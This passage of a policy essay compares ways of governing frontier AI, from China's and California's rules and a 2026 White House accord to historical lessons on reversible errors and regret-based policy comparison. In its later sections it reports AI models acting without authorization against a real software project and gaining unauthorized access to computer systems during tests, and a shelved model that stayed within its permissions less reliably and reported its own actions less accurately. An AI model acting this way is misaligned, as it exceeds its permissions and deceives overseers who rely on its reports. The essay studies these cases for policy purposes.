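The government also corrected its generative AI rule quickly. The April draft would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data and retrain a model within three months if it produced banned content. After companies and scholars objected, the July text instead required companies to take effective steps to improve the data, and it dropped the three-month limit. It also exempted models not offered to the public. The government reused the 2022 registry for the new rule and had registered about 300 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

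After that, the pace slowed. A fuller rule on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025, two years after the generative AI rule. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan.

China is the best evidence that small steps can keep up with the technology for a while, but much of its speed came from its political system. The Cyberspace Administration can issue rules without a legislative vote, and companies can't realistically challenge them in court. Its goals were also unusually clear. Mark and Morison found that Chinese policy treats AI mainly as a "stability risk", while the EU worries about a lack of public trust and the United States about falling behind in innovation. A government that mostly wants to control what chatbots tell people can see fairly quickly whether a rule works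 by using the chatbots. It would take much longer to tell whether a rule had made a model less likely to escape human control, and China's rules up to 2025 concentrated on content.

### California's second attempt

In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, avoid releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and, from January 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass deaths or comparable damage.

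Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He asked a group of experts for advice, and they published their final report in June 2025.

Newsom signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. SB 53 has no audit or shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

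The second bill also covers only the largest models, and a revenue test narrows it further, so it did not address Newsom's stated objection. He more likely signed it because publishing and reporting cost companies much less than liability. Anthropic endorsed it, and the industry as a whole fought it less hard than the first.

SB 53's one real strength as an incremental step is that it gives the legislature evidence on a fixed schedule. From January 2027, the emergency office must publish an annual summary of the incidents that companies report, and another state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers covered. But the recommendations have no effect until lawmakers pass another bill, and SB 53 itself took effect fifteen months after the governor vetoed an earlier bill.

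### The White House accord

President Trump began with orders and agreements instead of a law. His executive order of 2 June 2026 told the government to work with companies on protecting computer systems and developing advanced AI, while reducing regulation (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). Seventeen weeks later, on 29 September, he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

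The administration gave mixed signals about what would follow. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

The September text contained no dates. On 3 December, 65 days later, officials met the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and published some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set them out:

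- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor, and announces a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each has minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The White House said the controls are meant to check that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a sensible target after the summer's incident with OpenAI's agents, but Stan pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also write the minimum standards themselves.

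The accord shows that steps of this kind are fast but weak. Its last deadline falls four months after the signing, whereas Congress had several frontier AI bills before it in December and had passed none. SB 1047 would have required outside audits by law from the start of 2026. The accord calls for companies to hire auditors a year later, and a company that misses the date faces no penalty beyond embarrassment. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign.

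### The intervals and the speed of AI

Whether these intervals are too long depends on how AI changes during them. METR's assessment of Anthropic gives the best estimate for one company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They then compared recent progress on well-specified tasks (those with a clear, checkable goal) with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

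The main measure, a combined benchmark score, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The statistical range was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and stressed how uncertain that was.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' models. The published figures don't settle which explanation is right.

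The table shows how many months the progress made during each policy interval would have taken at the older pace. It uses METR's rough overall range of 1.3 to 3 and its central estimate of 2.

| Interval between steps | Length | If AI moves 1.3 times as fast | 2 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: accord signed to auditors hired | 3 months | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| China: synthetic media rule to generative AI rule | 7 months | 9 | 14 | 21 |
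| UK: white paper to regulators' plans | 13 months | 17 | 26 | 39 |
| California: veto to SB 53 in force | 15 months | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| China: generative AI rule to labelling rule | 24 months | 31 | 48 | 72 |

If California took another fifteen months to agree on its next step, and METR's central estimate held, models would improve in that time as much as they would have in thirty months at the old pace. METR's baseline period lasted only nineteen months.

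Faster AI progress can also turn a policy that was catching up into one that is falling behind. Suppose safety rules need two improvements a year to keep up with AI, and a government makes three, so it gains ground. If the pace of progress doubles, the rules need four improvements a year, and the government falls one further behind every year even though its officials work as fast as before.

Two things weaken this conclusion. First, benchmark progress on well-specified tasks is not the same as danger. In November, Epoch AI hand-graded six recent models and found that none met the standard it expects of its own staff on any task. Second, some rules stay current as models improve. California's duty to report an incident within 15 days works equally well for a stronger model, while a list of dangerous capabilities needs regular revision. Governments that move slowly should therefore prefer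 rules that describe the technology as little as possible.

Government expectations have also changed faster than the rules. Mark and Morison quote Ursula von der Leyen, who said in 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. She now expected this to happen in 2026.

### Who sees the results

Even when small steps come quickly, someone has to find out what the last one did. Travelwest's *Incrementalism (or muddling through)*, a note for transport planners, cites Lindblom's remark that officials know the past sequence of steps in a way outsiders do not. In frontier AI, officials are among the outsiders because the companies have that knowledge.

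METR had far more access than any legislator, and took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but METR kept the right to disclose that it had done so, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see roughly what is missing but can't judge it themselves. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is a reason for more people to examine it.

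Mowshowitz pointed out that anyone who looked only at released models could argue that the underlying rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump. The acceleration became clear only with the scores of internal models. He also noted that METR's team had not expected to find it, although he thought the companies' public warnings should have been enough to alert them.

The wording of official reports adds to the problem. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) described how the private version of Anthropic's August risk report expressed less confidence than the public one that the acceleration was below a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just under two, more likely too high than too low, but added that the company had plausibly already exceeded two. A legislator who read only the public version would have missed the company's uncertainty about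 whether it had crossed its own threshold. News reports then left out more detail. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised METR's finding as development "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", omitting that the finding was limited to well-specified tasks.

Anthropic's worry about helping its rivals is a serious reason for redaction, since a report meant to warn about accelerating AI research would do harm if it taught others how to accelerate it. But that is a reason to withhold parts of the report from the public, not from a few officials bound to secrecy. Mowshowitz wanted Congress to see the full report and suggested that it subpoena the company.

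The government has not been very open either. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish its framework for overseeing frontier models. Congress was being asked to legislate without seeing this earlier step, and the letter argued that policymakers there needed full access to it while they were writing a law.

Information is also missing about governments' own use of algorithms, where there are usually no competitors to worry about, so commercial secrecy cannot be the whole explanation. Mark and Morison collected examples of this. In the Netherlands, only 5% of the AI systems that public bodies had reported were in the public register. Britain's central register still had few entries years after it opened. If officials do not record which systems their own departments use, an incrementalist cannot tell whether the last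 rule about those systems did any good.

The accord could provide better feedback with few people. METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, so the same examination of all six companies would need about fifteen people over the same period. An auditor hired on 31 December who worked at METR's pace could finish by late March 2027. But the White House's list of commitments contains no date for the audit findings and no promise to show them to the government or the public.

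## Which mistakes can be corrected after they happen

An auditor's findings are useful only if somebody can still act on them. If an audit in March finds that a model on sale since December gives dangerous advice, the company can change the model or withdraw it. But if the company has published the model's files for anyone to download, it cannot change or withdraw the copies people already have, so learning by trial fails however skilled the auditor is.

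### Errors that people can see, afford and undo

Wildavsky returned to program budgeting in a 1978 article, quoted at length in *Has program budgeting failed the world over?* on the defence procurement blog Acquisition Talk. He wanted organizations to make their errors visible, limited in their damage and reversible, and thought program budgeting made errors harder to correct. An ordinary budget lists staff, maintenance and supplies, so an official can cut supplies without challenging anyone's purpose. A program budget funds objectives, so dropping an objective usually means dropping the organization that depends on it. An AI agency that Congress created to enforce one compute threshold would depend on that threshold in the same way, and so would have reason to defend it.

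A reader of the post fairly objected that outsiders had asked for program budgets because they wanted to know what their money achieved. Even if a budget is easy to correct, people may not notice its mistakes.

Trial and error works well for moving a bus stop, because passengers complain within days, the loss is small, and the city can move the stop back. Morone and Woodhouse had worked for Lindblom at Yale and dedicated *Averting Catastrophe* (1988) to him, but they thought that some environmental dangers were badly suited to trial and error. A single trial can expose billions of people. Some damage is permanent, as when a species dies out. There may be too many hazards to watch, since American companies were using more than 60,000 chemicals. It can also take a long time to learn that something is harmful. Scientists took about 25 years to gather persuasive evidence against the pesticide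 DDT.

A delay in discovering harm does more damage when use is growing. If production of a chemical doubles every five years and its harm takes 25 years to show, production will be 32 times as high by the time anyone knows.

*Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism* (Lustick, 1980) sets out four conditions that make small, uncoordinated steps less useful for coping with uncertainty. A hidden threshold could have that effect. A fishing fleet may raise its catch a little every year with no visible harm until the stock collapses, as the cod off Newfoundland did around 1990. Each increase looked like a success, and the last was no larger than the others. Canada closed the fishery in 1992, and the cod had still not fully recovered three decades later.

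Lustick's claim is relative. Where small steps do badly, a broad analysis may do better, but it may also miss the threshold. Canada's fisheries scientists, for example, overestimated the fish stock.

### Too early to know, too late to act

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course fairly easily but does not know what harm the technology will do. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission of the 1900s that thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time the harm is clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

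Vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic, shows the late stage of the dilemma. Morone and Woodhouse quote a Senate committee that complained in the 1970s that about 1% of American national output was by then tied to the vinyl chloride industry. If regulators had known earlier that the chemical caused cancer, they could have pushed companies towards alternatives before so many people relied on it.

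A government can also fail to act early because it lacks the will, even when it has some of what it needs to know. Workers making the lead additive for petrol died of poisoning in 1924, and doctors warned at the time about putting lead into the air. The United States began to phase out the additive only in the 1970s.

Collingridge advised people to expect mistakes and prefer options they can easily reverse. The most reversible option may be worse than the alternatives if the forecasts prove right. The advice is still good for AI, because rapid progress shortens the period in which people know enough to act and can still change course.

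### Wildavsky on resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky compared anticipation, preventing a danger before it does damage, with resilience, the capacity to recover afterward, which Narayanan and Kapoor later recommended for AI. He argued that people rely too heavily on anticipation, and he attacked the demand that nobody try anything until it is certain to be safe. A society that obeyed this demand would lose the benefits of new things, including the safety gained by learning how they fail.

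Wildavsky used jogging to show that the same activity can be both risky and safe. Running raises the chance of a heart attack during the run, but regular running lowers the chance overall. An official who considered only the risk during the run would ban it. Wildavsky also thought that money spent guarding against imagined disasters left a country with less for the disaster that actually came.

He accepted anticipation when people can predict a danger well and know how to prevent it, as with vaccines against a familiar disease. The worst AI scenarios fit neither anticipation nor resilience. Nobody can predict them with much confidence, which favours resilience, but resilience works only if society survives the first disaster in good enough shape to learn from it.

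Morone and Woodhouse proposed that a regulator could limit how bad an accident could be without knowing how it would start, let the activity continue within that limit, and then test whether the limit is necessary. They found parts of this approach in several American cases and were surprised by how sensible it was.

### Caution first, tests afterwards

Gene research is their best example. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared an epidemic, and he cancelled the experiment. From 1974 scientists voluntarily stopped the kinds of work that seemed most dangerous. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, banned six types of experiment and set safety conditions for the others. Riskier work required sealed laboratories and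 bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

Researchers then checked whether the fears were justified. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion of the laboratory bacteria, all of which died within days. In a "worst-case" experiment, scientists tried to make a dangerous organism by inserting a virus's DNA into the bacteria and giving them to mice. Only one of 13 combinations caused illness, and it did so far less often than the virus itself. The NIH loosened its rules in stages from 1978, and by the spring of 1982 it no longer banned any type of experiment.

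Critics suspected that biologists had united to protect their own work, and the NIH was both paying for the research and regulating it. But opponents could repeat the tests. Morone and Woodhouse thought this explained why the argument over gene research died down while the one over nuclear power did not.

The government could not contain the threat to the ozone layer in a sealed room. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that fluorocarbons, the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would break down the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The EPA banned most spray cans that used fluorocarbons in 1978 but left refrigerators alone, because replacing their coolant would have been much harder. The partial ban allowed more time for research at a modest cost.

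Estimates of ozone loss kept changing for years. The National Research Council put the eventual loss at about 16.5% in 1979, at 6 to 12% in 1982 and at 2 to 4% soon after. Then, in the mid-1980s, scientists at Harvard warned of a loss of about 15% if emissions kept growing. If the EPA had adjusted its rules to each new figure, it would have tightened them, loosened them and tightened them again, but the spray-can ban was cheap enough to keep throughout.

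In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which none of these estimates had predicted. Governments agreed to cut production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and the layer is slowly recovering. The first precaution was too small, and the error takes many decades to correct.

Toxic chemicals fit the approach least well. Farmers and officials had learned about pesticides by trial and error. Beekeepers noticed dead bees in the 1870s, and growers switched to less harmful sprays over the following decades. A 1976 law tried to prevent damage by requiring companies to notify the EPA at least 90 days before manufacturing any new chemical. By 1984 the agency was receiving about 1,250 notices a year and had roughly one month of one person's time to review each. It had rejected fewer than one in 250. Morone and Woodhouse could not tell whether companies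 had stopped proposing dangerous chemicals, whether few had been dangerous in the first place, or whether the EPA was missing them.

Chemicals already on sale were even harder to regulate. In 1989 the EPA banned most uses of asbestos, one of the best-known causes of cancer, but in 1991 a federal court overturned most of the ban.

### What reactors show about the limits of caution

Early American reactors followed the same plan as gene research. The Atomic Energy Commission put them in remote places such as the Idaho desert, and later enclosed them in buildings strong enough to hold the worst accident it considered credible. This meant officials only had to estimate how bad that accident could be.

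The largest reactor running in the early 1960s produced 200 megawatts, but in 1966 companies ordered 21 that were each about six times as powerful. Engineers could no longer promise that the building would hold if the core of such a reactor melted, so in 1967 the Commission decided to rely mainly on preventing a melted core, with wider safety margins and more backup systems.

To prevent accidents, officials had to think of every way a reactor accident might begin, and someone could always think of another. Each new possibility was a reason to add another pump or valve. The labour needed to build a reactor rose from about 3.5 hours per kilowatt for those due to open in the early 1970s to 8.5 hours for the early 1980s, and a 1979 government study expected 13 to 18 hours by the mid-1980s. Safety rules did not cause all of the increase, but both critics and defenders of the industry thought the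 regulatory process had failed.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania provides evidence for both sides. Maintenance staff accidentally cut off a water supply, a valve stuck open, and the instruments indicated that it was closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they turned off the emergency cooling, and they took over two hours to realise their mistake. Part of the core was destroyed. But the building held most of the radioactive material, and people living within fifty miles received an average dose from the accident of less than 1% of what they get from natural sources in a year.

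The reactor therefore survived a long series of errors, as its designers had intended. But the purpose of prevention was to foresee the sequences of events that could damage a core, and nobody had foreseen this one. Morone and Woodhouse concluded that regulators had exchanged one dilemma for another, because they had no way of knowing when a reactor was safe enough.

The book's larger claim, that good strategy helped the United States avoid a catastrophe, is open to doubt. Its five cases all come from one country, and a good record over a few decades might be luck. Lowrance's review, *And Grappling With Its Risks*, considered the book in the context of the Bhopal chemical disaster, the Challenger space shuttle explosion and the Chernobyl reactor accident. Chernobyl partly supports the book's argument, since the Soviet reactor had no full containment building of the American kind.

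A sealed test environment that is adequate for one AI model may not contain a much stronger one. A regulator who then falls back on preventing mistakes will have to anticipate everything the model might do.

### Nuclear strategy

In 1969, Wildavsky observed that systems analysis had done best on nuclear strategy, where nobody could learn from experience. That observation fits awkwardly with his attack on PPBS.

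In the early 1950s, Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND studied where the Air Force should keep its bombers. They found that a surprise attack could destroy many of those on bases near the Soviet Union before they took off. The Air Force moved towards keeping its bombers in the United States and using foreign bases mainly for refuelling. No commander could have discovered this weakness by trial, because the first trial would have been a nuclear war.

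Under PPBS, the civilian agencies that got least out of analysis were often those that could have learned by trial. A department can run two job-training programs in two cities and count who finds work. Nuclear strategists had no such alternative to analysis. The PPBS story is therefore more complicated than central analysis failing and trial and error working. The Pentagon also had a head start and a Secretary who could move money, so the subject explains only part of its success with analysis.

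Two things limit how much an AI planner can learn from this. Nobody can say whether the nuclear analysts were right overall, because good analysis, fear or luck could each explain the peace. Their successful studies were also narrow. Wohlstetter asked where to put the bombers, and did not try to compare them with schools and hospitals. The case supports careful study of a particular error that a country could not survive, but gives little support to Johnson's hope of planning everything together.

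Even nuclear forces had some experience to learn from. In November 1979, a training tape made American warning computers show a Soviet missile attack. Officers checked other sensors and found no sign of one. The command responsible later built a separate site for its tests. Near misses like this are valuable because they reveal an error while doing almost no harm.

### Sorting AI errors

The same questions have different answers for AI mistakes that are often discussed together. The ratings below are rough, and those in the last two rows are the most disputable.

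| Error | Will people see it in time? | Can society afford it once? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed model gives customers bad advice | Usually, through complaints | Yes, though some victims cannot | Yes, the company can change or withdraw it |
| A hiring program is biased | Often not, since each applicant sees one rejection | Yes | Partly: the company can stop using it, but the jobs have gone |
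| A model fails a safety test before release | Yes, if the test covers the fault | Yes | Yes |
| An AI agent acts against outsiders during a test | Only with good monitoring | So far | Depends on how far the damage spreads |
| A company releases the weights of a dangerous model | Perhaps only after someone misuses it | Depends on what the model can do | No |
| Companies automate AI research carelessly | Poorly, because the evidence is inside the companies | Unknown | Perhaps not |

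Releasing a model's weights openly is the clearest irreversible case. The developer cannot recall the copies or force anyone to install a fix, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Theft of the weights has the same effect, so a company that keeps its model closed but guards it badly may end up in the last column without choosing to.

Sebastian Raschka estimates that the best open models trail the best public closed ones by about three months. That lag gives society a trial run, because during that time people can use a new ability only through companies that can still switch it off.

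The value of the trial run depends on how fast people find faults. Suppose users and testers have a 20% chance each month of discovering a serious danger in a new ability. They would find it within three months about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), and within six months about 74%. A rule could therefore require developers to offer a very capable model through their own servers for some months before publishing the weights. But researchers and small companies would wait longer for a model they can study and adapt, and a developer in a country without the rule could publish at once.

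### A shelved model and a test that went wrong

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to add it to ChatGPT the next month. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its permissions and one of whether it reported its own actions accurately.

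This mistake was correctable because OpenAI found the fault before customers could use the model, and the company lost some revenue but could still train another. But OpenAI alone made the decision, and a company with less money or a stronger rival might have released the model anyway. Comparing a model with an earlier one is also a weak standard if the earlier one was not safe enough.

Holding back a release protects customers but not people whom a model harms during development. After the incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. It delayed certain larger runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. A developer can easily reverse a pause of this kind, so it risks less by trying one.

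In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a model with open internet access in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted without authorization against a real software project. A human reviewer stopped the attempt, and the institute found no resulting harm. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the incident partly to staff having judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and not reconsidering quickly enough as models improved. Staff shut the tests down within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security software because nobody was monitoring the test as it ran.

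AISI now intends to allow internet access only where its staff can justify it, to monitor tests live, and to check that each task has a legitimate solution. It is moving to the approach the NIH started with in 1976, which was to set restrictions first and make exceptions later. It also admitted that in several cases the difference between failure and success had been small and had depended on alert people.

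Other organizations made similar discoveries that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems because an outside evaluator had misconfigured a test environment. People can learn from near misses like these only if they hear about them, and the companies and the institute published theirs.

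### The view that most AI harms are correctable

Most AI harms so far can be corrected. A company can update a chatbot overnight, whereas a city needs years to move a freeway. Courts can award compensation, a legislature can ban a new kind of abuse, and an employer can go back to reading applications by hand. This record supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that governments should concentrate on resilience, and it gives little reason to restrict what companies build. Both conclusions are probably right for the first row of the table and for most ordinary uses of AI.

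The ability to correct mistakes is less reassuring when nobody sees the harm. A biased hiring program is easy to replace, but it may run for years before anyone notices the bias. Fixing a system also doesn't necessarily undo the harm to its victims. A company can fix a chatbot after it has encouraged someone to commit suicide, but the family has still lost a relative.

Counting harms can also mislead. Suppose 99 AI failures cost $10 million each and one costs $100 billion. The 99 add up to $990 million, so the single failure accounts for about 99% of the total loss. A government that designed its policy around the typical failure would be right in 99 cases but miss nearly all the damage. An obvious objection is that the large failure is a guess, whereas the smaller ones have already happened.

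Mistakes of excessive caution are especially hard to see. If a regulator blocks a model that would have helped to find a drug, the patients who might have taken the drug will never know. The NIH could correct its excessive caution because it let most experiments continue under containment, and those experiments supplied the evidence for relaxing the rules. Reactor regulators had no comparable way to test their rules and mostly added requirements. A law that keeps powerful models in closed, monitored testing can produce evidence for loosening it later. The draft treaty on superintelligence would produce far less evidence because it would also prohibit much of the research.

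## Comparing AI policy designs when nobody can give the odds

A legislature has to choose its first AI rules before any rule has produced evidence, and if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, nobody can give sound odds of an AI catastrophe. RAND, the institute whose economists had earlier shaped program budgeting at the Pentagon, developed a way to compare policies without odds.

### Starting from the policy instead of the forecast

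In April 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the organisation's combat modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying that their computer simulations offered insight rather than predictions. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the models' predictions.

*Shaping the next one hundred years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes *robust decision making*, a way to use models when nobody can give the odds. An analyst runs a proposed policy through a model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time, and looks for what the failures have in common. The decision makers revise the policy to deal with those failures, and the analyst tests it again. The aim is a policy that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

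Under PPBS, an agency's financial plan gave one cost for each program in each future year. An analyst looking for a robust policy would want several hundred versions of that plan and would look hardest at those in which the program failed. She would also ask what someone has to believe to prefer one policy to another, a question two officials can answer together even if they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Robert Lempert thinks this matters for public trust as well, arguing in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) that advice built on predictions often undermines trust when experts are sure to be surprised.

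### A water plan in 200 futures

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. In 2005 it wrote a 25-year plan that called for using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water but did not consider climate change. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND helped the agency test the plan in 2007. The analysts ran it through 200 cases with different assumptions about the climate, social and economic conditions, and the agency's success in building what it had promised. They counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate.

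The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases. Three of the six uncertain factors explained the failures, but only when they occurred together: rainfall dropped by 10% or more, the amount of rain soaking into the aquifers dropped by 3% or more, and climate change affected imported water more than the agency expected.

The analysts then kept the plan's early investments but had the agency check every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and act if the gap passed a set size. Checking and responding cut the failures to about 30, which was almost all of the eventual improvement. The agency adopted this version and added some early spending on recycling and on storing water from wet years, which brought the number down to 25.

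The analysts chose cases to cover a range of assumptions, and a different range would have given a different count, so the 120 failures do not mean that the plan had a 60% chance of failing. The model also assumed that the agency always noticed the gap and acted on it. Real agencies sometimes don't, as when the EPA took ten years to complete a review of its particle standard that was due in five.

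Another RAND study shows how much a policy's estimated cost can depend on one easily overlooked assumption. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, and in 2002 Congress guaranteed part of insurers' losses. When the guarantee came up for renewal in 2007, the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions over thousands of runs. The two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. If Congress covered almost any share above zero, the guarantee saved taxpayers money.

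Congress renewed the guarantee, though it might have done so anyway. Forecasts about AI laws contain a similar assumption, that an official who could block a large company's most popular model would do so.

### Early uses in AI policy

Researchers have applied the method to AI policy, but mostly to economic questions. *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) tested 81 packages of incentives and penalties for automation in thousands of scenarios. The model separated automating work that people now do from improving processes that machines already run. All of the best packages strongly encouraged improving existing automation, whether the aim was growth or less inequality.

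Sytsma could do this because economists already have models of growth and can measure income. The study does not cover catastrophes. To test a licensing law in the same way, an analyst would need a model of how the law changes companies' behaviour, and how that behaviour changes the chance and size of a disaster. Nobody has such a model that both sides of the AI debate would accept.

Others have proposed using the approach for AI safety. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested using existing software to generate thousands of scenarios instead of preparing for the few most likely ones. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) recommended this kind of stress test for AI companies' own safety policies. Mengesha also proposed a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical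 infrastructure and government agencies would state in advance how they would respond to a set of imagined crises. They could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. The registry would need no computer model, which makes it more practical for AI, but it is only a proposal.

### Regret, with invented numbers

A simpler comparison needs only a few futures and a measure called regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have done there:

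regret of a policy in a future = its cost in that future − the lowest cost of any available policy in that future

A policy's regret in a given future is how far it falls short of the best policy for that future. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested choosing the policy whose largest regret across possible futures is smallest, which requires no probabilities.

Suppose a government is choosing between three policies. Under full licensing, every advanced model needs a permit from the start. Under small steps, the government adds a modest rule whenever it sees harm. Under light duties with triggers, companies report what they are doing, and strict controls apply automatically if somebody finds a danger named in the policy. The scores below are invented and combine the harm that AI does with the burden of the rules. Higher is worse, and regret is in brackets.

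| Policy | Mild hazard | Severe hazard, time to correct | Severe hazard, no time | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full licensing | 40 (35) | 30 (10) | 35 (0) | 35 |
| Small steps | 5 (0) | 25 (5) | 100 (65) | 65 |
| Light duties with triggers | 15 (10) | 20 (0) | 45 (10) | 10 |

If the hazard turns out to be mild, small steps cost the least, at 5. Licensing costs 40 in that future, so its regret, the amount by which it exceeds the lowest cost, is 35. If the hazard is severe and leaves no time, licensing costs the least, at 35, and small steps cost 65 more. Triggers cost the least in only one of the three futures, but their regret never exceeds 10, so they have the smallest worst-case regret.

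Other reasonable rules give different answers. A government that cared only about the worst possible cost would choose licensing, which has a worst cost of 40, compared with 45 for triggers. RAND's analysts often count the futures in which a policy's regret stays under some limit. If the limit is 10, triggers pass in all three futures, and each of the other policies passes in two.

### Where the triggers lose

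The result depends heavily on the figure of 45 for triggers under a severe hazard with no time, which assumes that the triggers work in time. The controls could arrive late if officials argue for months about whether a model has crossed the line, as evaluators did over Anthropic's research threshold. If the figure rises to 70, the largest regret for triggers becomes 35, the same as for licensing. Above 70, the largest regret is smaller for licensing.

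Probabilities can also change the choice, for people who are willing to use them. Suppose only the mild hazard and the severe hazard with no time are possible, and the severe one has probability p. The expected costs, which weight each cost by its probability, are:

- Small steps: 5 + 95p
- Triggers: 15 + 30p
- Licensing: 40 − 5p

Small steps cost less than triggers when 65p is less than 10, so when p is below about 15%. Triggers cost the least when p is between about 15% and 71%, and licensing costs the least above that.

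People can therefore choose a policy without an exact probability. Someone who puts the danger at 20% and someone who puts it at 60% should both choose triggers. But someone who puts it at 2% should choose small steps, and Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that estimates of catastrophe often differ by a factor of ten or more. Many disagreements in the AI debate probably affect which policy a person should choose.

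Late triggers narrow the range of agreement. If their loss under a severe hazard with no time is 70 instead of 45, they have the lowest loss only when p is between 25% and about 42%.

### Five designs in the same futures

Most real proposals combine several kinds of rule, which fail in different circumstances and need regulators to know different things.

Pre-release approval does worst if the hazard is mild, because the regulator holds up harmless models and nobody sees the benefits lost to the delay. It also fails if the danger arises before release, while a company is using a new model internally to write code or do research. The regulator needs a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones before the public has used either. Suppose companies submit 50 models a year, two of them dangerous, and the test catches 90% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones.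 The regulator would block about seven models a year, about five of them harmless, and would let a dangerous one through about once every five years. If the same two dangerous models were among only ten submissions, about 70% of the blocked models would be dangerous. Approval therefore makes more sense for a handful of frontier companies than for the whole industry.

Evaluators inside companies can see dangers that arise before release, and they cost little if the hazard is mild. They fail if the danger comes from a developer that has no evaluators, such as a foreign company or a group modifying an open-weight model, or if nobody has the authority to act on their reports. Regulators do not have to know in advance what the danger will look like, but they need people who would recognise it and still report it after years of working alongside the engineers.

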